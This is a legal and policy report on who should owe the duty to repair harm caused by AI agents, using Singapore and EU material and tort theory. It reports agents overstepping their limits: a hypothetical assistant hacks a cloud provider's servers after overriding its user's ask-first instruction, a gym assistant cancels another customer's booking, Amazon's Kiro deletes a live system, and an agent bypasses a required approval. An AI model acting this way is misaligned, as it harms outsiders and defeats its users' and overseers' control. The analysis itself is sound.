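# Assigning the duty to repair harm from AI agents before they are deployed

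## What has to be repaired when an AI agent causes harm, and by whom

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write code and answer customers, and individuals use them as personal assistants. When an agent causes harm, someone has to stop it, tell the people affected, undo as much of the harm as possible, pay for the rest and fix the cause. Together, these tasks make up a remedial duty. Courts usually decide who owes this duty after the harm occurs, often by asking who was at fault, meaning who took less care than they owed or did wrong on purpose. Under advance assignment, lawmakers or the companies involved decide before the agent is deployed who will owe the duty if harm occurs. They can make the duty depend on fault or apply regardless of fault.

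The duty has to fall on a person or an organisation, because an agent cannot answer for anything itself. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an agent has no career or professional standing to protect, and that prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of a bad action. DeBardeleben argues that liability (a legal obligation to answer for harm, usually with money) affects an agent only through the choices of the organisation that runs it, so the organisation has to turn its liability into controls and records before the agent acts. Otherwise, liability matters only after the damage is done.

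### Agents and the parties around them

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group from government, universities, law firms and industry, instead describes agents by their common features. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A chatbot only produces text, which a person can then act on. In an agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) picks the next step, and the software around the model carries it out with tools such as a browser, a database connection or a payment service.

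How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats separately. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is its freedom to choose how to pursue its goal. An agent that can only read a company's files has a small action-space however freely it plans, while a computer-use agent, which clicks and types on a screen as a person would, has a very large one. Autonomy ranges from agents that need human approval for every action to agents whose records a human checks afterwards, if at all.

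Several companies usually stand behind one agent, and each controls a different piece of it.

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying model | Training, safety tests, limits built into the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies the tools that the agent calls | How a tool works, who may use it and how often |
| System provider | Builds the model into an agent and supplies it to others | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps |
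| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own organisation's purposes | Permissions, permitted uses, human supervision |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | The request, and the data and access that go with it |
| Outsiders | Feel the effects without having chosen the agent | Almost nothing |

One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that sells its own assistant to the public is also a system provider, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both the system provider and the deployer.

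### Alice's assistant and Andrew's gym

The Singapore group worked through a hypothetical case involving most of these parties. Company Y provides a computer-use agent as a personal assistant. Under its terms of use, customers may give the agent everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings but may not use it for anything illegal. They remain responsible for the agent's actions, which may sometimes be unexpected. Alice, a customer, gives her agent a secure link to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details. Cloud provider Z hosts the document. With each new task, Alice instructs the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly told it otherwise.

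One day she tells it to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, and the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data. Z has taken the security measures that are standard in its industry, and the agent gets in anyway. The break-in causes Z further downtime and financial loss. It also, by accident, makes public other documents that Z hosts, and some of the people whose personal data leak later lose money to identity thieves. In the reasoning text that the model generated before acting, the break-in counts as a high-impact step on which the agent would normally have consulted Alice. But Alice was asleep, and the class might soon be full. (Such text is not always a faithful account of why a model acts, as the group noted.)

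The group did not estimate the losses in dollars. To compare what each party would pay under different rules, suppose that Z loses $40,000 and the people whose data leaked lose $60,000 between them, for a total of $100,000.

Company Y is the system provider and Alice is the user. Y relies on a developer and on the tool provider whose software operates the browser. The case has no deployer. The group considered calling Alice one because she set the agent's goals and limits, but decided against it. Z and the people whose data leaked are outsiders, although Z fits slightly awkwardly because agents were already using its service to fetch documents.

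A milder event of the same kind made the news in Australia in August 2026. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that a man going by Andrew asked his assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into an agent, and reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. It got round the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check whether users had the right to cancel other people's places, so the agent removed the first person on the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to reverse this, but it could not. He later had it email the booking software's supplier about the flaw.

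Online commenters doubted Andrew's account because he works for a company that sells AI products, so some caution is reasonable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, nonetheless treated the report as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what its user meant.

### Cause, fault, repair and reporting

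People arguing about an incident often conflate four questions: who caused the harm, who was at fault, who must repair it, and who must report it. The answers can be four different parties.

Cause is a matter of fact, and with agents the facts can be hard to establish. In Alice's case, the break-in caused both losses, but the model's training, Company Y's safeguards, Alice's request and some weakness in Z's defences all contributed to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance jointly written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, warns that identical prompts can lead an agent to take different actions. Where several agents share a job, fragmented logs can also obscure which of them went wrong.

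Fault is a judgement about conduct, so a party can cause harm without being at fault. Alice's request started the events that led to the harm, but few people would call it careless to ask an assistant to book a class. Perhaps nobody was careless, a possibility the Singapore group took seriously.

A law, a court or a contract assigns the duty to repair, and can assign it to a party that neither caused the harm nor did anything wrong. A motor insurer, for example, pays for crashes in which it had no part. Sometimes only one party is in a position to do the repair. Only Z can close access to the exposed documents on its servers, even though Z is a victim. A rule can therefore require one party to do the repair and another to pay for it.

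Reporting an incident to a regulator or a shared register, so that others can learn from it, depends on who knows what happened. Z sees an intrusion but may not know that a personal assistant caused it, and Alice is asleep. If Company Y keeps records of its agents' actions, it may be the only party that can link the intrusion to the assistant. It may also have the most to lose by reporting, if the report can be used as evidence against it.

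### The five parts of the remedial duty

The duty to repair covers five tasks: stopping the harm, notifying those affected, restoring what the agent damaged, compensating for any remaining loss, and correcting the cause. Companies can prepare for all five before deployment, but they can prepare for some better than others.

Stopping the agent is the easiest step to prepare. It takes a working off-switch and a person with the authority to use it at any hour. Company Y could halt Alice's agent, and so could the developer if Y reaches the model through the developer's servers. A developer that has released its model for download cannot stop the copies other people run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend providing ways to interrupt a running task, and default settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a human. IMDA's framework contains a rule that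 fits Alice's case almost exactly, which is to deny the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Alice had asked for something close to that, but only in a prompt, and the agent overrode it. A block in software outside the model would not have depended on the agent's judgement.

To notify people, a company has to know whom its agent has affected, which requires logs. The six agencies advise that agents should not be able to write to these logs. IMDA advises giving every agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, which would help trace an intrusion like the one at Z to its source. The company also needs a contact point, so that an outsider who notices the harm first can report it without being a customer or knowing which model was involved. In Alice's case, the identity theft came after the leak, and a person who hears about a leak early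 enough can cancel a card or watch an account.

No plan can make every harm reversible. With backups, Z can recover its systems, and it can make the documents private again, but it cannot take back what strangers have already copied. Andrew's agent could not return the other customer to the queue, though someone with proper access to the booking system presumably could. Where technology offers no way to reverse an action, a contract can provide one. The IMDA discussion paper gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases only once a week. The company can negotiate beforehand for a right to cancel any purchase within the week. The six agencies recommend a mechanism for returning a misbehaving agent to a version known to behave well. That would not restore files or bookings the agent has already changed on someone else's system, but the agencies also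 ask for finished tasks to be reversible. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as permanent deletion or sending a message, IMDA wants a human to approve the action first.

Compensation requires a party with money. A company can set aside a reserve or buy insurance before deployment without knowing how large the eventual bill will be. The choice of payer matters as much as the amount, because a large developer can easily pay $100,000, while the same bill could bankrupt a young company in Y's position and leave Z with little compensation. One idea in the Singapore paper is to name a single party to pay first.

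Correcting the cause is the hardest part to plan, because nobody yet knows what the cause will be. Companies can at least decide in advance who will investigate, which records the other parties must hand over, and who must act on the findings. More than one party may have to make repairs. At Andrew's gym, the software supplier could add the missing check on cancellations, but the agent would still be prone to exploit the next such gap. The developer and whoever configures the agent would have to correct that. For such investigations, the six agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for causes in the whole system, not only in one faulty component.

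Nearly all of this advice is voluntary, and it concerns an organisation's dealings with its own staff, suppliers and customers. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in internal policies, and IMDA wants them to clarify obligations with outside suppliers in their contracts. Both are forms of advance assignment, but they do little for outsiders such as Z, because an internal policy is not a promise to them and a contract ordinarily gives rights only to its parties. Private assignment can also be one-sided when one party writes the terms. Company Y's terms make Alice responsible, although she had no part in building the agent and was asleep when it acted. A claim that outsiders can rely on has to come from the general law or from a fund open to them.

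### Negligence, strict liability, no-fault schemes and recourse

A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant took too little care and so caused the loss. To recover its $40,000 from Company Y this way, Z would have to identify something Y should have done, such as a further safety test, and show that it would have prevented the break-in.

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it caused, even without proof that it was careless. Under product liability, a common form of strict liability, the claimant must also show that the product was defective.

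A no-fault scheme is a fund or insurer that pays for covered harm regardless of who was careless. The people whose data leaked would have to prove their $60,000 loss and show that the scheme covers that kind of loss.

Recourse is the right of whoever paid the victim to recover money from others who share responsibility. If Y had paid the whole $100,000 and a court later found the developer 30 per cent responsible, Y could claim $30,000 back from the developer.

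These rules mainly transfer money. They can give a company a reason to install an off-switch or answer outsiders' calls at any hour, but they do not directly require either. To assign the whole duty to repair harm in advance, a lawmaker must also specify these tasks and who must perform them.

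## Whether the duty to repair should depend on fault

In the case of Alice's assistant, an AI agent broke into cloud provider Z's servers to book a class, and outsiders lost $100,000. If the duty to repair depends on fault, the outsiders can recover that money only from someone who took too little care. Otherwise, lawmakers can decide in advance who must pay, whether or not that party was careless. Philosophers and lawyers debated this choice long before AI agents existed, mostly for ordinary accidents such as car crashes and burst reservoirs.

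### The case for fault

The main moral argument for fault comes from corrective justice, the principle that someone who wrongs another person owes that person repair. In the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib's strict version, a wrong is a single injustice between the person who does it and the person who suffers it, and a court undoes that injustice by awarding damages. The reason for giving the victim money must therefore also be the reason for taking it from the defendant. Z's loss explains why Z should receive $40,000, but it does not explain why Company Y should pay. If Y had been careless towards Z, that would explain both. Weinrib rejected strict liability because it lets a claimant win by showing an injury without showing a wrong.

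Jules Coleman also defended corrective justice, but his early annulment theory required only that somebody cancel wrongful losses, so a public fund could do it instead of the wrongdoer. Perry, in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, contrasts this theory with those that tie repair to a particular injurer and a particular victim. (Tort law is the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence.) Coleman later moved towards those theories and accepted that wrongdoers themselves owe the repair. But even his earlier theory covered only wrongful losses, so it too would give Z nothing if nobody wronged Z.

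The philosopher Erin Kelly, in *Reparative Justice* (2018), argues that a person who caused harm can have a duty to repair it without having acted badly enough to deserve resentment or punishment. Someone has to bear the burden of the harm, whether the person who caused it, the victims or a wider group of people who did nothing wrong. For Kelly, the causer's conduct must be faulty enough to make it morally better for the causer to bear it than for either of the others. A minor lapse might be enough, but there must be some fault.

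Many people also find it unfair to charge a careful company as much as a careless one. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that how fair it is to make someone pay compensation depends on how responsible they are for the harm. Two companies might sell similar assistants, one of which tests its agent heavily while the other barely tests at all. If both agents break into a server and both companies owe the same amount, the careful company's testing has not reduced what it owes for the break-in. Members of IMDA's working group raised this worry about strict liability. Others replied that careful companies also release their agents knowing how unpredictable they can be.

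Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, discusses a more sweeping objection by the legal philosopher Alan Brudner. Brudner wrote that under strict liability people have no right to act in ways that happen to injure others, and that any action might do that. On this reading, nobody would be free to act. But a duty to pay for harm does not ban the activity that caused it. Y could keep selling assistants and pay for the occasional break-in as a business expense. The objection has more force for Alice, because a single large award could ruin her.

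Defenders of fault can also point out that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technology before. Most members of IMDA's group thought that the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case, could handle many disputes over agents. They cited a 2020 contract case from Singapore. Because the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had failed to update its security credentials, trading software owned by the firm B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades as a mistake. The court upheld them because B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the software. That reasoning may not apply to agents, which can make choices their programmers never contemplated, but the court settled the dispute without a new statute.

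An agent's unpredictability does not automatically defeat a negligence claim. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. The group gave the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it might never have imagined theft, but it would have known that a trading agent can lose people money.

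In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt C$812 after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, accept that accountability worked here but stress how favourable the conditions were, with one identifiable victim, a single chain of causes and a tribunal equipped to hear the claim.

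Harder cases may need some changes to the rules. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted refinements but no fundamental overhaul, because courts have met similar difficulties elsewhere. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. If a doctor fails to treat a patient properly and nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have worked, courts can award the patient's loss multiplied by the probability that the failure caused it. Suppose Y skipped a safety test that had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the break-in. Victims who lost $100,000 would receive $40,000. The rule makes causation easier to prove, but the victims must still discover that Y skipped the test.

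### Alice's case as a negligence claim

To recover from Y in negligence, Z would have to prove that Y owed Z a duty of care, that Y breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote, meaning that Y could reasonably have foreseen a loss of that type. IMDA's working group considered each requirement in turn under Singapore law, which resembles other common law systems on this point.

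Even establishing a duty of care is difficult. A carelessly built computer-use agent could foreseeably damage somebody's systems, but Singapore courts also require proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides. Y had no dealings with Z, and Y's agent could have ended up on almost any server, so a duty to Z would seem to imply a duty to everyone. Z could answer that Y sells its agent for use at scale, and that people already expect software companies to patch weaknesses in their products. Some members of the group added that a company with more control over an agent has more reason to keep possible victims in mind.

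To establish a breach, Z needs to show what a party should have done but did not. The group went through the measures within each party's control.

| Party | Care that a court might expect | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses | The model's reasoning text classed the break-in as high-impact, and the agent went ahead |
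| Tool provider | A tool that works properly, perhaps with known harmful sites blocked | The browser tool correctly carried out the actions that the model chose |
| Company Y | Safety tests, features for human approval, disclosure of remaining risks | Y warned of unexpected actions; the case does not describe its tests |
| Alice | Sensible instructions and some supervision | She told the agent to ask first, and was asleep |
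| Cloud provider Z | Industry-standard security | Z met the standard |

None of this proves that anyone was careless. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user, and it doubted whether such a user should have to watch a general-purpose assistant constantly. The developer and Y are likelier defendants, since their safeguards plainly failed. But safeguards for general-purpose agents still have limits, so a failure does not prove negligence. If both companies tested as thoroughly as anyone in the industry and disclosed what they found, each may have taken reasonable care despite the break-in.

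Reasonable care also doesn't require every possible precaution. American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, which Herbosch describes. Under this test, a defendant who omitted a precaution is negligent only if it would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose Y expects twenty break-ins like this one a year across all its customers, for an expected loss of $2 million. Making users approve every step on an unfamiliar system would prevent them but cost $3 million in extra work and lost customers. Under the Hand test, Y may omit the precaution, leaving outsiders to bear $2 million a year in losses that Y knew to expect.

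If Z finds a lapse, it must still show that the lapse made a difference. The agent's reasoning text suggests that a better-worded prompt from Alice would not have helped, because the agent mentioned her instruction and then overrode it. But such text is not always reliable, so a court could give it little weight. Some members of IMDA's working group thought courts could manage these problems of proof as they have managed difficult evidence before. Others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model, since the answer may lie in the quantity and quality of the training data. Z could easily spend more on expert witnesses than the $40,000 it hopes to recover. The European Union considered letting courts presume a causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm, but did not adopt the proposal.

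Remoteness depends largely on how a court describes the harm. If the court describes it as financial loss, Y could have foreseen it. If the court describes it as loss from a criminal break-in, Y can reply that nobody expects a booking assistant to attack a cloud provider, and the group thought this arguable. The losses of the people whose data leaked are more remote, because identity thieves acted between the break-in and those losses.

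If the duty to repair depends on fault and everyone took reasonable care, Z bears its $40,000 loss, and the people whose data leaked bear their $60,000 loss. They had even less say over the agent than Alice did.

### The case for separating repair from fault

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) predicted this kind of result for machines that learn. People normally answer for a machine because they control it, and an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by explaining what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Neither has enough control over a learning machine. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The lift had adjusted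 its own settings to the traffic in the building, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay.

This argument alone gives no reason to compensate victims. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together and considers it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. A careful company would say the same in its own defence. The responsibility gap supports separating repair from fault only if we also assume that victims should not bear the loss. Matthias comes close to this premise when he observes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault.

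Some writers doubt that the gap exists. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" lead people to underestimate human control over AI. Kim thinks the real difficulty is that many people each contribute to the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. If Kim is right, faultless incidents are rarer than they look, but Z would still have trouble proving which of several companies was at fault.

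The legal philosopher Tony Honoré offered a firmer basis for separating the duty to repair from fault, because he denied that responsibility requires fault. *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (Honoré, 1998) gives the example of someone who unavoidably trips another person. Nobody is to blame, but the one who did it should apologise, help the other up and, if necessary, take them for treatment. Honoré also holds that parents whose children break a neighbour's window should pay for it, even if the parents did nothing wrong and are not legally liable. He reasons that anyone who acts takes a chance on the outcome, so people who take credit for good results must also accept responsibility for bad ones.

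Honoré held that those who control a situation that may turn out well or badly are entitled to the benefit and must take the risk of the corresponding loss, which he called taking the rough with the smooth. He applied the wider idea of responsibility to businesses and states as well as individuals. Company Y designed the assistant and earns subscriptions when the assistant books classes. On Honoré's principle, Y should also bear the loss when the assistant breaks into a server, however carefully Y built the assistant.

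However, the argument does not establish a full duty to compensate. Honoré accepted that a blameless person may sometimes owe only an acknowledgement and an apology. Peter Vallentyne makes a related point in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, where he treats responsibility for an outcome and the duty to compensate those it harmed as separate moral questions. Honoré's principle also comes from several areas of law, including sales and property transfers, where the person taking the risk is usually the one who could lose. Its closest match to Y's position is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays outsiders for wrongs that employees commit at work.

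In *Distributing responsibilities*, David Miller starts from the victims and asks who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right. He calls this obligation remedial responsibility. He insists on an answer because he finds it "morally intolerable" (quoted by Brooks) to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. Dzah lists six connections that Miller treats as relevant in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). A party may have caused the harm, be morally to blame for it, or be responsible for the outcome in roughly Honoré's sense. It may also have benefited, be able to help, or belong to the same community as the victims. Dzah reads Miller as giving these connections equal weight.

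Miller wrote about nations and deprivation, so applying the account to companies is only an analogy, but it works quite well for Alice's case. Y, the developer and Alice all helped to cause the break-in. The two companies earn money from the agent, and Alice wanted her class. Y can stop the agent at any time, only Z can make the documents private again, and the developer probably has the most money. Ties of community are a reason to assign the duty to the public, which could pay through a fund. So even if nobody was to blame, there are still grounds for assigning the duty to somebody.

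Fault and the ability to act may assign different parts of the duty to repair to different parties. Few defenders of fault would want the party running an agent to leave it running until a court had ruled on that party's negligence, or want a victim to leave private documents exposed because it was the victim. Whoever can stop the harm or warn people should do so at once, and fault matters much more in deciding who pays.

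Correcting the cause also tends to require several parties. In *Taking responsibility responsibly*, Erck quotes Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who wrote about injustice that arises from social structures, as saying that political responsibility "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results". In her view, people involved in such structures are obliged to work with others to change them. For agents, that could mean the developer retrains its model and Y adds a block outside it, without first establishing which of them was negligent. Young's approach helps less in deciding who owes Z $40,000.

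In 2016, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, proposed "faultless responsibility" for harms that arise when many people's individually harmless actions combine. By default, everyone in the network that produced the harm counts as fully responsible, whatever they intended, so that all of them have reason to improve the network. Floridi modeled this partly on strict liability. It suits an agent with several companies behind it. But Alice also belongs to the network, and unless an exception were made for her, she would carry the same responsibility as companies with far more control.

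Liability without fault is harder to defend when it is imposed decades later under a rule that nobody had announced, which is another reason to assign the duty in advance. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, discusses people whose past greenhouse-gas emissions harmed others through no fault of their own. She points out that those who would make blameless people liable usually appeal to an existing social practice, such as strict liability. If lawmakers assign the duty before a company starts selling agents, the company can raise its prices, buy insurance or stay out of the market.

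### Guilt, escape and bargaining power

Critics of no-fault repair may worry that paying looks like a confession. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends a kind of responsibility that need not justify blame or punishment. It concerns how people should conduct themselves given their own connection to an outcome. The law sometimes goes further and collects payment from a thing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe how courts can seize and sell a ship to satisfy a claim when its owner is out of reach, and nobody thinks the ship guilty. (They suggest seizing the operating funds of ownerless AI agents in a similar way, which would help victims only if the agent had any.)

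Under a rule that applies to every provider, Y must pay whether or not it was careless, so its payment is also not evidence of carelessness. Under a fault rule, payment does suggest carelessness, which gives a company a reason to blame someone else. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system that it was supposed to repair, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be part of the explanation, but Medsker and Virmani report that Amazon had also never extended its two-person approval rule to cover the agent's decisions. They see the engineer as a moral crumple zone, a term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

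Another worry is that separating the duty to repair from fault lets the guilty off. Brooks makes this charge against Miller in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, arguing that Miller's theory could leave a state with no duty to remedy suffering that it caused and was to blame for. Similarly, a wealthy developer or a public fund might pay for Y's recklessness. Recourse against whoever was at fault answers this worry. Suppose a fund pays the victims within a month, and investigators later find that Y had switched off the agent's approval step to make bookings faster, despite earlier break-ins. The fund could then claim the $100,000 back from Y, and a regulator could also fine Y. Honoré likewise separated blame and punishment from responsibility and required something more for them, such as the capacity to make a rational decision.

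But recourse has to work in practice. Brooks also complained that no international mechanism held blameworthy states to account. A fund with no investigators or no access to a company's logs would likewise struggle to hold a blameworthy company to account.

Fault rules let careless people off too. Zipursky observes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that a negligent driver who injures someone is liable, while one who happens to injure nobody is not. Keating (2006) likewise notes in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* that accident liability depends heavily on matters outside a person's control. A company that never tests its agent owes nothing if the agent happens to cause no harm, while a company that makes one small mistake may owe $100,000. Compensation is a poor measure of guilt whether or not liability depends on fault, so lawmakers who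 want to punish recklessness need separate penalties.

Alice accepted Y's terms, which make her responsible for everything her agent does, before the harm occurred. But she had no power to negotiate them and could only accept them or do without the assistant, so her agreement is weak evidence that they are fair. The terms could still be fair, because people can have fair duties they never chose, such as Honoré's examples of paying taxes and helping a friend in need. But a duty that consent cannot justify needs another basis, and Alice had little control over the agent and little to gain from it. Y chose the agent's tools and permissions and collects the subscriptions, so a duty on Y towards outsiders seems fair even if Y is a small company. If a powerful developer made Y sign away any claim against it, Y's loss of recourse is unfair, but it does not justify leaving Z unpaid.

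Members of IMDA's working group worried that each company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with the whole burden. Singapore and some other jurisdictions already limit such disclaimers in certain cases. The group also expected stronger parties to keep pushing liability onto weaker ones, whatever the liability rules. A law that made Y pay outsiders would therefore do little for Alice if Y's terms of use let it recover the money from her, so lawmakers would have to limit those clauses too.

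### Losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented

With recourse and separate penalties in place, the two sides largely agree about cases in which Y was careless. If Z can prove the carelessness, Y should bear the cost in the end. If Z cannot prove it, defenders of fault can support changes within negligence law, such as the record-keeping requirements, presumptions that help claimants and quicker forum for consumer disputes that the group suggested. The two sides disagree mainly about the version of Alice's case in which everyone took reasonable care. The victims, Y or the public must then bear $100,000, although none of them did anything wrong. Kim treats fault and strict liability as about equally respectable general standards and does not choose between them, but in this situation the choice determines who pays.

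Weinrib's view gives a court no ground for moving the loss from the victims to Y. Y's conduct is also not faulty enough to make Y pay under Kelly's test. Honoré's principle places the loss on Y by considering control and benefit. Y and Z may be equally blameless, but Y chose to run the risk and earns money from it.

Part of the disagreement is over what "reasonably" means. Nobody could have predicted this particular break-in, but some members of IMDA's working group argued that companies can foresee in general that agents will do unexpected things. They cited a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, so it bypassed the approval and released the fix. On this view, a provider that gives an agent more autonomy accepts the risk that comes with it. The objection is that such general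 foresight has no natural limit, so if Y must answer for anything unexpected that its agent does, it cannot estimate what it may owe. The group discussed capping the amount and limiting how far down a chain of consequences liability should reach.

Under the Hand test, Y reasonably declined to spend $3 million a year to prevent the break-ins, because the expected losses were only $2 million. Defenders of fault conclude that Y did nothing wrong and owes nothing. Their opponents can accept that Y did nothing wrong and still ask why outsiders should cover the $2 million. If the assistant is worth selling despite the break-ins, its earnings should be able to pay for those losses, and if they can't, selling it looked worthwhile only because other people bore part of the cost.

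Public money is the remaining option. Herbosch sees a strong argument for society bearing part of the risk in some cases, because AI development can bring future benefits, such as fewer road accidents, that companies cannot yet charge for. That argument applies better to self-driving cars than to an assistant that books classes, since most of the assistant's benefits go to Y and its customers.

The group left the question open but listed considerations that might help to answer it, including what companies had disclosed, how far those who bore the risks also received the benefits, and whether people had reasonably relied on the agent. Disclosure may justify making Alice bear some of her own losses, because Y warned her and she chose to use the assistant. Nobody warned Z or the people whose data leaked, and they gained nothing from the booking, so disclosure cannot justify making them bear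 theirs.

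## How product liability assigns repair without proof of carelessness

Product liability is one way to assign losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The manufacturer bears them if the product was defective. Courts developed the rule for physical goods, and from 9 December 2026 the European Union expressly extends it to software, including AI systems.

### The exploding bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. According to a later history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages. She sued the bottler, although she could not identify anything it had done wrong, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

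In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a majority of the California Supreme Court upheld the award under *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. The doctrine applies only if the defendant controlled the thing that caused the injury and the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence. An engineer had testified that the glass industry's pressure tests were "pretty near" infallible. The majority concluded that proper inspection would have revealed any flaw in the bottle.

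Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but found the reasoning roundabout. The bottler had presented evidence of considerable care, but the jury could still find against it, so the company was in effect liable without negligence. Traynor wanted to impose that liability openly. He argued that an injury can be an "overwhelming misfortune" for the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. The manufacturer can also anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring. A victim who has never seen the factory can hardly rebut the manufacturer's evidence of care. Traynor's view became California law in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*.

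Company Y could spread its losses in the same way. If it has 200,000 customers and its agents' break-ins cost outsiders $2 million a year, full compensation would add $10 a year to each subscription. But Traynor was describing a constant, general risk, such as bottles occasionally bursting, which suits insurance. When thousands of assistants run on one model, a single flaw could cause thousands of break-ins in the same week. Loss spreading is also a weaker reason to compensate Z than to compensate the people whose data leaked, because Z is a cloud provider and can also buy insurance and raise its prices.

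### Software under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm that defective products cause to people. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information alone, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it. OpenClaw, which ran Andrew's gym assistant, is open-source, so the exemption could affect people harmed by home-assembled agents.

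The rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December".) Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. However, an old product can count as new if an update makes it riskier and changes what it does in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Y might meet these conditions by giving an existing assistant a much more capable model.

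A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, a victim there must rely on existing Austrian law or seek damages from the state for the delay. Courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

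### Defects and the companies liable for them

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions, foreseeable uses and misuses, and any ability to keep learning after sale. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so Y would not avoid liability just by giving notice that its agent may take unexpected actions.

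The test concerns the assistant's safety, not Y's conduct, so Y could not avoid liability merely by showing that approval steps would cost more than the losses they prevent. A court might still consider cost when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect.

Victims can sue the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both. Alice could sue Y and probably the developer, whose model is a component of the assistant. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells another firm's agent under its own brand, or if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

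If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If it has neither, they can sue the company that handles its warehousing and delivery. A distributor is liable only when no such company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request.

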